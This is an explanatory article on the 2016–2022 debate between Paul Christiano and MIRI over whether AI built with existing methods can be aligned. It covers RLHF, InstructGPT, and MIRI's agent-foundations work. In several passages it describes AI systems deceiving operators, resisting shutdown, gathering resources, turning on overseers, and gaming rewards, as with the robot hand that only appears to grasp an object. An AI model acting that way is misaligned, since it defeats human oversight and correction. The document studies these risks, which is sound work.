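# The dispute over prosaic AI alignment, 2016 to 2022

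## The question, the people and the sequence of exchanges

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its operators intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Much of the work on it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work humans can do. Nobody had built one by 2016, so researchers had to guess how it would be built, and their guesses shaped what they studied.

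In November 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano published his case for aligning systems built with existing methods. He used the term "prosaic" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that engineers would reach by extending known techniques, without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thought aligning such a system was probably infeasible and argued that people first needed a much deeper understanding of what intelligence is. The two sides argued in public until 2022 about whether AGI built with existing methods could be aligned with methods of the same kind.

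The answer affected where a good deal of research effort should go. If Christiano was right, researchers could start at once on systems resembling those engineers already knew how to build. MIRI thought that work would probably fail at the point where it mattered, and that the years were better spent on theory.

### How the systems in question are built

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small network can take the brightness of each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit and return ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. With random weights the answers are useless, and no programmer could set the weights by hand.

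Gradient descent is the usual procedure for finding better weights. It changes each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the loss, which is a measure of error. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input by *w*, and there is one training example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1 the loss is 16, and its slope, 4(2*w* − 6), is −16, so raising *w* reduces the error. The procedure subtracts the slope times a small step size from *w*. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves from 1 to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. A second step brings *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3, the right value. The same principle applies to large networks, which have billions of weights. Training produces a long list of numbers that performs well, but no engineer has designed the steps by which it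 does so or can easily read them off, and much of the dispute goes back to this.

Unlike the example above, many tasks have no correct answer to compare against. No table gives the right move for every chess position, for instance. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number, called the reward signal, that grades the outcome. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training adjusts its weights to make the kinds of moves that led to wins more likely. People can also supply the grades. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as TIME describes it, humans rank a system's responses by how helpful they are, and the system learns to produce responses that it predicts they will rate highly. The raters don't have to define helpfulness. Christiano was one of the technique's principal architects.

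A reward signal is only a stand-in for what people want. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk for a general audience, uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's reward is 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. That reward ignores the floor, so a flood does not lower it, and further buckets make it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. The broom's reward is therefore not an objective we would want a system to optimise fully. Researchers later used the term "outer alignment" for the question of whether a training objective meets that standard.

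Even if the training objective is good, the system may end up with a different goal. For example, a program might be rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and every training maze might have a green lamp above the exit. A network that heads for exits and one that heads for green lamps would earn the same reward in training, and would behave differently only in a maze where the lamp is somewhere else. A system can therefore earn a lot of reward without having reward as its goal. Inner alignment is the question of whether the trained system pursues the training objective or some other goal that did well in training.

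### The participants

Christiano made his proposal before he worked full-time at OpenAI, though he is often described as its representative in the dispute. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists him that September as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, with a recommended grant of $50,000 for a project on human oversight of AI systems. He had already joined OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, as an intern, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (2016). The OpenAI Foundation states that he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and was a researcher there when Filan (2021) interviewed him in the middle of the last round of debate. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he returned to OpenAI in September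 2026 with an appointment to the foundation's board.

The main voices on the other side were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its executive director in the early years of the dispute. When people in the field spoke of "the MIRI view", they usually meant some mixture of what these two and their colleague Benya Fallenstein thought. The institute as a whole was less uniform, so an argument of Yudkowsky's was not automatically MIRI's. In 2016 it had a second research agenda besides agent foundations, its mathematical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making. In this second agenda, Taylor (2016) and colleagues at MIRI set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, many of which already interested mainstream researchers. The agenda drew on Christiano's own writing and required solutions to work on systems far more capable than today's,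 so a solution could not depend on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI later, spent much of his time there analysing proposals for prosaic alignment.

Several others joined the debate in its last phase, and *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the page that collects the transcripts from that phase, gives their affiliations. Richard Ngo had by then moved to OpenAI, Rohin Shah worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Carl Shulman came from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded much of this research. They disagreed with Yudkowsky on various points, but none of them was there to defend Christiano's programme as such. Ngo opened by saying that he was not confident any particular method would align an AGI, and that he was uncertain how hard alignment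 would be, across a broad range of possibilities.

### What both sides accepted from the start

Neither side thought advanced AI safe by default. They shared a set of premises that many AI researchers of the time would have rejected.

One claim, which philosophers and alignment researchers call the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. An extremely capable system could have a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and a mind picked at random from all possible minds would have values far from human ones.

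It becomes alarming when combined with a second premise, instrumental convergence. Certain intermediate steps will usually serve a system's final goal, whatever that goal is. For example, a system built to make paperclips will make more of them if it has more steel and money and is not switched off. A capable enough system with almost any goal therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid correction. While its operators can still stop it, it also has a reason to deceive them about what it will do later.

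The remaining premise is that when a system maximizes an objective, the result tends to be strange in a way its designers did not foresee, and a rule against that particular result seldom fixes the problem. The rule blocks one bad solution, but the system keeps searching for high-scoring ones. If the broom's owner adds a penalty for water on the workshop floor, the broom has reason to send the overflow down the stairs. If he installs an off switch, the broom has reason to guard it, since it cannot refill a leaking cauldron while switched off.

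By 2021 the dispute was no longer about orthogonality, instrumental convergence or the possibility of superintelligence. In his preface to the first transcript, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), Yudkowsky recalled that he used to have to argue for all three, but that the people close to Open Philanthropy whom he now talked to had other sticking points. Christiano had also granted from the beginning that if prosaic AGI had arrived the next day, nobody would have known how to align it. The remaining dispute was over whether research on known methods could change that.

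### The exchanges in order

For the first few years the two sides argued mostly through essays. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) links to a post on why Christiano and MIRI's researchers were pursuing different directions, and to a follow-up by Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the 2016 agenda, on the motivations for agent foundations. The exchange became more like a conversation the next year, when Yudkowsky wrote a critique of iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme of letting a person consult many copies of an AI, training a new AI to imitate the result, and repeating. MIRI (2018) published the critique two months later, nearly unedited, with Christiano's replies inserted in the text.

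The parties did not agree on a statement of where they differed during these exchanges. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a set of interview notes, records that many of his disagreements with MIRI were still "messy" and that nobody had made them precise. This helps explain why the participants eventually tried live discussion. In the table below, the dates from September to November 2021 are when the discussions took place, according to MIRI's index. The discussions were published later.

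| Date | Exchange |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Taylor and colleagues at MIRI publish an agenda for aligning advanced machine-learning systems |
| 19 November 2016 | Christiano proposes prosaic AGI as the main focus of alignment research |
| By 16 February 2017 | Taylor writes up the motivations for MIRI's agent foundations research |
| 2018 | Christiano publishes "Takeoff Speeds", on how suddenly AI would pass from human ability to far beyond it |
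| 19 May 2018 | Yudkowsky's critique of iterated amplification, dated 16 March, appears with Christiano's replies |
| November 2018 | The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, reprints Christiano's 2016 post |
| May 2020 | Hubinger compares eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI |
| 5–14 September 2021 | Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss the difficulty of alignment and the growth of AI capabilities |
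| 14–24 September 2021 | Christiano and Yudkowsky, joined by Cotra, discuss the pace of AI progress |
| 25 September – 4 October 2021 | Ngo and Yudkowsky return to alignment difficulty and to AI that does science |
| 19 October – 27 November 2021 | Christiano and Yudkowsky discuss near-term predictions and human intelligence |
| 6–14 November 2021 | Shah and Yudkowsky discuss how alignment might fail |
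| 15 November 2021 | MIRI publishes the first of the transcripts |
| 28 February – 2 March 2022 | The last transcript appears, followed by an open question thread |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky publishes a list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal; Christiano answers with his agreements and disagreements |

### The late-2021 conversations

The conversations are the largest record of the dispute. MIRI set up several channels on Discord, a chat service, and invited researchers from other organisations to discuss their disagreements there. Soares moderated the first discussions. He and Ngo also kept running summaries in shared documents, where others commented, and the published version includes these alongside the chat.

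*2021 MIRI Conversations* credits Bensinger with editing and posting the series. According to the introduction to Ngo and Yudkowsky, he and his helpers corrected typing errors and a handful of confusing sentences, put some messages in a clearer order, and removed nothing of substance except the names of people who did not wish to be cited. MIRI left the logs mostly unedited to give readers "a relatively unfiltered snapshot" of the debate. Twelve of the thirteen posts are chat logs, and the other is a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky about methods of forecasting AGI.

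Unlike an essay, a transcript of this kind shows readers which objection drew which reply and where someone gave up on an explanation. It also preserves accidents of the conversation. Some of Yudkowsky's answers look evasive or come long after the question because, as he noted afterwards, he had come to the first session with points to make while Ngo had come with questions. He asked readers not to report any of his replies as his "main" argument, because what he says depends on what the other person already finds obvious. The logs are therefore good evidence of how he answered Ngo's or Christiano's particular doubts, but weaker evidence of how he would rank his own reasons.

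Shah (2022) summarized the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field. The final log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), opens with the participants commenting on an earlier version of that summary. The series closed with a question thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), in which one reader asked why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a single connected picture of the future while his opponents did not. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky did think about the future differently, but probably differed more in how they communicated.

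## Christiano's case for aligning systems built with existing methods

In his post of 19 November 2016, Christiano argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. His case did not depend on prosaic AGI being likely. He put the chance that people would build it at more than 10%, and thought this high enough to matter because nobody would know how to align the result.

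### The argument of the 2016 post

Christiano saw no convincing argument that existing methods would stop short of AGI. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with programs that relied on their authors' understanding of how to think. He also thought that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given the same family of methods a 10 to 20% probability, long before the recent successes of neural networks.

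Christiano expected engineers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, because other known methods would need new ideas to surpass human performance. Reinforcement learning works best with a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as profit. He gave the example of a decentralised autonomous organisation, a company run by software without managers, in which a learning system receives the company's profit as its reward. The system might make cheaper widgets, which is good for everyone, but the same reward also encourages it to influence government policy and to extort or manipulate people when doing so raises profit.

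As long as the shareholders control the hardware and the reward signal, they can collect what the company earns. If the law can also restrain the company, the public probably benefits too. Both conditions fail once the AI systems become much more powerful than their owners and the police. The shareholders would then need a system that represents their interests, but engineers only know how to build one that increases a numerical score.

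People could respond by agreeing to keep these systems weak or under close supervision. Christiano thought they would probably manage, but with a significant risk of trouble. Anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could quickly overtake the honest majority. He compared the situation to nuclear weapons.

Christiano doubted that the alignment problem would get easier once prosaic AGI existed. Engineers would know which approach had worked, and having the system might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. But prosaic AGI by definition involves no new insight into intelligence, so building it would not necessarily provide the insight that alignment research lacked. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might learn superhuman skills, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment,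 but nobody could write code for any existing alignment proposal or even say which experiments to run. If building the system would not change that, researchers lost little by starting work on alignment before it existed.

Another worry was that alignment research would depend on details nobody yet knew, such as the architecture of the network. Christiano argued that not knowing these details would reduce the value of the research only by a limited factor. In the extreme case, every possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment. If three designs have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a researcher who spends an hour on the most likely one has a 50% chance of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance would let her work on the right one for certain, which would double the expected value of her hour. In general, knowing the design multiplies the value by at most 1/*p*,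 where *p* is the probability of the most likely design. With ten equally likely designs the factor would be 10, but Christiano thought that the details most likely to matter were large choices of architecture, and that there were fewer of those.

A reader objected that the formula should use the least likely design. If researchers divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities and the design with a 20% probability is the one that gets built, only a fifth of their work was useful, and knowing the design in advance would have made them five times as fast. Christiano replied that he meant the expected value of the first hour of work, which goes to the most likely design. His limit is therefore an average, and most of the field's work could still turn out to have been on the wrong designs.

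Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times more if AI arrived within fifteen years than if it arrived later. He expected diminishing returns, so an hour would add more if AI arrived early, when fewer people would have worked on the problem. Suppose the chance of an early arrival is 20%. The early case then counts for 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the late case for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which gives the early case about 70% of the total weight. An AGI that arrives early is also more likely to use existing methods, since there is less time to discover others. A researcher could therefore think prosaic AGI unlikely overall and still choose to work on it. This argument depends heavily on the factor of ten, which Christiano offered as a rule of thumb. With a factor of two, the early case would have only a third of the weight.

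Christiano added that the work would probably still be useful if AGI needed some new idea, because its builders would use many of the same techniques. If alignment turned out to be easy, researchers should be able to find that out quickly and move on.

### His answer to MIRI

In the post, Christiano also replied to MIRI's pessimism. He argued that nobody could justifiably be very confident that the task was infeasible, because that is a claim about every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of. The claim that no attacker can break into a computer system is hard to justify for the same reason. He thought the arguments for infeasibility fell far short of the rigour needed.

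Christiano thought the research worthwhile even if MIRI was right, since it might show why the problem was so hard. People would then know that they could not catch up on alignment after building AGI, and that avoiding a catastrophe would depend on coordination among developers. He expected AI researchers to want very strong evidence of this kind before they seriously considered other ways of building AI.

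Christiano's point about unsolvable problems shows that confidence in failure is unjustified, but not that success is likely. Someone choosing between two research programmes needs to compare their chances of success. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he put the chance of solving the alignment problem on paper, in advance, at one in three or better. He thought MIRI's researchers would say it was close to zero.

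The estimate came from his experience with algorithms. He said many problems in that field turn out to be impossible, many of the rest take a year of effort, and many others take ten or a hundred. Few cleanly stated problems are both solvable and extremely hard. He named factoring large numbers as one that researchers had worked on for a very long time, making many small improvements. He also granted that the messier a problem's statement is, the more plausible it is that solving it just takes a lot of work. This weakens the comparison, because nobody had a clean statement of the alignment problem.

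### Competitiveness and the search for obstructions

An aligned system that costs far more than an unaligned one may not help much, because people will go on using the cheaper one. Christiano therefore wanted aligned systems to be competitive, meaning nearly as efficient as any other system people could build with the same methods. In his 2021 interview with Filan, he said that if AI is a very efficient way to get things done and nothing else comes close, people who dislike its effects have no good way to opt out. He pictured a world with ten bad employees for every human, in which people gradually lose track of what is going on. He told AI Impacts that MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that did one thing.

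In 2017 Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine-learning agenda the year before, set out the disagreement as a list of 18 intuitions. Four were shared premises about the dangers of advanced AI, six supported agent foundations, and eight supported Christiano's approach.

According to one of these eight, almost every technical problem is either tractable or impossible for a good reason. Taylor's example comes from statistics. Suppose engineers train a program on photographs taken by day and use it at night. Two programs could agree about every daytime photograph but disagree about every nighttime one, and the engineers could not tell from the training data which to trust. They cannot get a guarantee for the night photographs, however clever they are.

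If most problems are like this, a researcher can alternate between proposing obvious solutions and looking for reasons a whole class of solutions must fail. A good reason, or obstruction, shows her which part of the goal to give up. Christiano applied this method to the full problem of building aligned and competitive AI, and he meant to keep that goal until an obstruction ruled it out. Taylor thought this was partly why Christiano's research looked so optimistic.

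Several of Christiano's other intuitions concern the kind of solution he was looking for. He thought that safety researchers, as a small share of all AI researchers, were unlikely to invent better methods than everyone else, so they should look for ways to align whatever methods turn out to work. If a system is competent because gradient descent found weights that score well on some measure of competence, its aligned counterpart should be competent because gradient descent found weights that score well on competence and alignment together. To measure alignment, a person might spend a day examining a decision that the system made in a second, provided that only a small fraction of decisions need this. Other AI systems could help the person examine the decision, which is the idea behind iterated amplification.

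Christiano also thought that a system could serve people's limited, everyday wishes before anyone had worked out a theory of ideal decision-making, since people may have no such theory themselves. Taylor believed that MIRI's researchers were wary of this idea because it was vague and the old confusions might return when someone tried to make it precise. Christiano expected the details of reasoning to be as untidy as those of biology, and took the success of neural networks as evidence that systems do best when they learn how to reason.

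The two sides were closer than the division suggests. One of the six intuitions on MIRI's side was that simple rules of reasoning can work even for questions without quick feedback, such as scientific questions about distant galaxies. Christiano mostly agreed, and favoured theoretical work on how an aligned system could acquire such rules. Taylor considered this a great deal of progress.

She found all 18 intuitions at least somewhat compelling and remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's programme. But she noticed that his goal included finding a way to convert any capable system into an aligned one that performs as well, which may be far harder than finding one good AI design.

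### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about alignment, replied to Taylor's list that he was more pessimistic than either side. He doubted that anyone would find a clean obstruction, because some possible program is almost certainly both aligned and efficient, and no proof can rule it out. But he expected aligned systems to take far more resources to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons. A system that serves complex human values is more complicated than one that makes paperclips, and engineers have to design, maintain and secure the extra parts. Putting a human controller at the centre of the system creates further security problems. Each new version must also preserve the values of the previous one.

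Christiano expected alignment to require extra work, but he hoped that this work would grow more slowly than the project it belonged to. For example, if alignment adds 10% to the cost of a $1 billion project and the added cost grows linearly, it also adds 10%, or $10 billion, to a $100 billion project. If the added cost grows with the square root of the project's size, it is only $1 billion, or 1%, for the larger project. Christiano guessed that the cost would grow more slowly than linearly, but he found both possibilities plausible. He also thought his most ambitious goal might fail for a program that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation that the model rates highest. He knew of no way to make an aligned version of such a program that worked equally well.

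Dai also argued that even a proven obstruction would persuade few people, because it would cover only a small part of the possible designs and developers would assume that another route existed. Christiano thought it would be enough to persuade developers about the research programme they were following, since they could then change course or accept other precautions. Dai pointed out that two techniques might each have an aligned version while their combination had none. Christiano planned to work through single techniques first and combinations later, and admitted that this had little chance of success without new abstractions.

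Dai also worried that a well-meaning AI might let other systems argue its owner into false beliefs about what is valuable. Christiano still called such an AI benign, just as a window is benign although it can't protect anyone from a disturbing sight. He saw the danger as a separate problem that at most halved the value of alignment work. Let *P*₁ be the probability that humanity learns to coordinate before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic without alignment, and *P*₂ the probability that it does so before the next hazard after that. Solving alignment is worth 1 − *P*₁ if no further hazard exists and *P*₂ − *P*₁ if one does. If *P*₁ is 20% and *P*₂ is 60%, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The argument requires that, if humanity has not learned to coordinate before advanced AI, it has at least an even chance of doing so before the next hazard. Dai thought an even chance was much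 too high an estimate.

The objection about the overhead of alignment is difficult to answer with theory, because Dai named no single obstacle that research could remove. The natural test is to build systems, try to align them, and measure how much overhead this adds.

### Learning from human preferences

Christiano had been writing since 2015 about training AI on human evaluations of its behaviour. By his later account, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought the idea impractical because human judgement was too expensive. A learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can grade all of it. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered testing the idea with a program as the judge, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him to use people.

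In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reduced the need for human judgements by training a second network to predict them. Their system acts in a simulated world, and a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. The person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The second network learns from these answers to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour. Reinforcement learning then trains the acting system to maximise this predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies more clips to compare.

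The rewards and the answers are connected by a formula. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total predicted rewards of two clips. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

*P* = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

If *R*₁ is 2 and *R*₂ is 1, *P* is about 73%. If the person chooses clip 2 anyway, gradient descent adjusts the network to raise *R*₂ relative to *R*₁. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings likewise gives the probability that one beats the other. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, the researchers assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random.

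The researchers tested the method on simulated robots and Atari video games, and hid the real score from the system. Contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison, so the 700 comparisons behind each of the main robotics results took between 35 minutes and an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time was enough for most of the original tasks, and on some of them the system did better than one trained on the real score. About an hour of feedback also taught it new behaviours, such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward by hand. The feedback had to continue during training to keep the system from exploiting weaknesses in the predicted reward. Both sides of the dispute had expected this problem with maximising a stand-in, and it appeared even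 in a video game.

Christiano meant to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018. Colleagues at OpenAI completed the first such project in 2019, and the company later used the work in its products. The best-known early result was InstructGPT, which started from GPT-3, a network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. Such a network continues whatever text it receives, which is different from doing what the user asks.

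In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, describe how they trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test and took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked the model's answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the researchers trained a reward network to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to train the model to score well with the reward network, without further human labels.

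The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should draw only on the text supplied, InstructGPT invented material in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. It could also follow instructions about computer code and in other languages, though both were very rare in its training data. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it had not merely learned the preferences of those who had.

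These results bear on Dai's question about the disadvantages of alignment. Ouyang and colleagues found that the training made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, which they called an "alignment tax". Mixing in more of the original next-word training removed most of the loss without making the contractors like the answers less. For this model, then, alignment did little harm to performance and made the product better. But the contractors were grading answers they could read and judge, and Dai and MIRI were mainly worried about systems whose work people cannot judge. Ouyang and colleagues also say that they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and they do not claim to have aligned it to human values in general.

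The same sequence has since become routine. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes turning a text predictor into an assistant by training it first to imitate good answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The main change it reports is scale, since modern systems often train on millions of examples, some written by people and some generated by other models.

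### What the two sides made of it

After the release of ChatGPT, Christiano wrote a defence of this work, calling it a basic solution that researchers needed before they could make progress on harder problems. He had always expected the simple version to have problems, because people often cannot tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a capable system might behave well until it could turn on its overseers too quickly for them to respond. He thought it unclear whether these problems would become fatal before AI had transformed alignment research. Many possible remedies, including iterated amplification, also involve training on expensive human judgement, so he thought somebody had to get such training to work first. He did not regard every improvement in the technique as progress on alignment.

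Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019, before InstructGPT, that MIRI's researchers had conceded a lot on outer alignment over the previous four years. But they still held that his proposals only moved the core difficulty elsewhere. He was not convinced that there was a core difficulty of the kind they had in mind, and wanted stronger support for the claim.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the objection that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards whatever people find convincing, even when it is false. It cites a robotic hand in the 2017 experiments. People judged the hand by video, so it could win approval by appearing to hold an object, whether or not it was holding one. Christiano accepted that some bad behaviour looks fine, but answered that researchers could study such failures more easily once they had systems that produced them.

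Some people in the safety community thought the work had done harm by making AI more profitable. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that training models to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well, and that the public would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

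Christiano also thought the experience counted against Yudkowsky's frequent dismissal of alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. He wrote that some of those plans were not much more complex than human feedback with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers could reach them in small steps.

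## MIRI's case that intelligence must be understood first

Christiano wanted to align whatever systems existing methods produced. MIRI's researchers thought that people who could not explain how a system reasons would make early design mistakes and discover too late that they could not fix them. They wanted a theory of reasoning and decision-making before anyone built a machine more capable than its makers.

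### Why the theory had to come first

MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), starts from the limits of testing. It describes an experiment with a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for good designs by varying the best ones so far. The algorithm's task was to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Its circuit used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A test is a simplified model of the world too, and a system that searches well may exploit whatever the model leaves out. Soares and Fallenstein thought that extensive testing and a gut feeling that the good behaviour would continue were not enough for machines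 smarter than people.

MIRI wanted designers to know exactly what problem a system should solve and why they could expect that system to solve it. Explaining why a system would work had to wait until there were practical designs to examine, but defining the problem was theoretical work that people could already do.

Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, whereas in a calculation each step follows from the last. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a player draws the tree of all possible moves and replies and works back from the ends of the games to the present position. The tree is far too large for any computer to search, but programmers can use it to understand what a practical program approximates when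 it looks six moves ahead and counts the pieces. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligence in general. They granted that engineers often build things before anyone has the theory, and that someone might build a superintelligent system out of poorly understood rules of thumb, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align it.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) makes the same point by imagining people who try to land on the Moon before they understand Newtonian mechanics or calculus. If they pointed the rocket at the Moon, they would miss, because the flight takes about three days and the Moon moves about 75 times its own width in that time. A stronger engine would not solve this problem, and engineers who had never heard of orbits would not know what to change. MIRI saw its abstract research as the equivalent of working out calculus.

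Soares used the programming language C to show how a small early decision can become a lasting problem. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero, called a null, and a program reads until it reaches one. The designers could have stored the length in front of the text instead. If a program reserves room for 10 characters, receives 50, and copies until it reaches the null, the extra 40 overwrite whatever came next in memory, and an attacker can choose what they are. The decision dates from the early 1970s and was still a major source of security holes more than forty years later.

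MIRI considered it a mistake to build AGI by gradient descent, because the makers of such a system cannot read its reasoning. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that even if researchers made current systems much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without any model of the process, and that humans pursue goals other than the one evolution selected for.

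These comparisons depend on intelligence having a compact theory, as rocket flight does. Christiano expected reasoning to be messy and doubted that such a theory exists. In 2018 he also objected that trying to understand intelligence first postpones the key difficulties.

### Reasoning under logical uncertainty

The 2014 agenda listed six topics. Four belonged to what MIRI called highly reliable agent design: how an agent should model a world that it is part of, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about facts it has not had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. The other two were how to make a system corrigible, meaning disposed to accept and assist correction or shutdown, and how to get a system to learn what people value.

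Reasoning under logical uncertainty means reasoning about facts one has not worked out. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a closed box that has one opening for a ball and two exits. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated device that carries the ball to one of the exits. Suppose an observer does not know which machine is in the box, but thinks there is a 70% chance that it is one that sends balls left. Under ordinary probability theory, she should assign a 70% probability to the left exit. Now suppose she gets the complete blueprint, which determines where the ball will go. Ordinary probability theory assumes that she knows every consequence of what she knows, so she can assign only 0% or 100%. But tracing the ball's path may take her a week, and until then she does not know which exit the ball will take.

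An AI system would be in her position almost all the time, because it cannot follow every consequence of a plan or work out in advance everything a piece of software will do.

One remedy is to let the reasoner consider combinations of statements that may be contradictory, and discard any that prove to be. Suppose the observer considers two statements: *A*, that the ball trips a lever, and *B*, that it leaves by the left exit. Each can be true or false, so she gives each of the four combinations a weight of 1/4, and the probability of *B* is 1/2. After an hour she works out that tripping the lever always sends the ball left, which excludes the combination where *A* is true and *B* is false. *B* is true in two of the remaining three, so its probability rises to 2/3. When she establishes that the ball does trip the lever, only the combination where both are true is left, and the probability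 of *B* rises to 1.

The hard part is choosing the starting weights. Equal weights work for two statements, but a general reasoner needs weights over the infinitely many statements of arithmetic. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed weights with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no computer could even approximate them.

MIRI hoped that a solution to the problem of logical uncertainty would show what makes reasoning under it reliable. Designers could then judge a real system's shortcuts against that solution, as chess programmers can judge theirs against the full game tree. Other parts of the agenda also depended on solving the problem, because an agent that is part of the world it reasons about can never calculate everything that world will do, so it always reasons under logical uncertainty.

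In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a method called logical induction, which treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the market price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. If the prices are wrong in some regular way, a trader with a simple rule can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Logical induction sets the prices so that no trader whose rule a computer can run reasonably fast can do this. For a distant digit of π that nobody has calculated, it eventually gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10%, unless the digits follow an easily computed pattern.

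The method is far too slow for practical use. Soares wrote in 2018 that machine-learning researchers were not using it and that nobody had intended them to. He was excited because, a few years earlier, no one could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. He called the result an interesting hint about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics.

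### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

The 2014 agenda made no assumption about how or when people would build AGI. By 2016, progress in neural networks had persuaded some at MIRI to study the possibility that AGI would come from machine learning. MIRI announced that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its research team, would spend most of their time on this for at least a year. They would focus on systems that carry out limited tasks on instruction, rather than systems that try to improve the world on a large scale. Their agenda had eight problems, which the table lists with small examples, mostly from the announcement.

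| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Noticing ambiguity | All the training pictures of tanks are cloudy and all those without tanks are sunny. The system should ask about a tank in sunshine. |
| Informed oversight | A system that writes stories should also report what a judge needs to know, such as whether it copied them. |
| Imitating people | If a second program checks the imitation, the system has reason to copy only what the checker can detect. |
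| Conservative concepts | After studying 100 burritos, a system should make ordinary ones, although tiny ones are cheaper. |
| Goals about the world | The system should put a strawberry in the room, and gain nothing by tricking its own sensors. |
| Low impact | A system that builds a house for a homeless family should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials. |
| Mild optimisation | The system should stop when it has achieved its goal fairly well. |
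| Averting instrumental incentives | The system should have no reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. |

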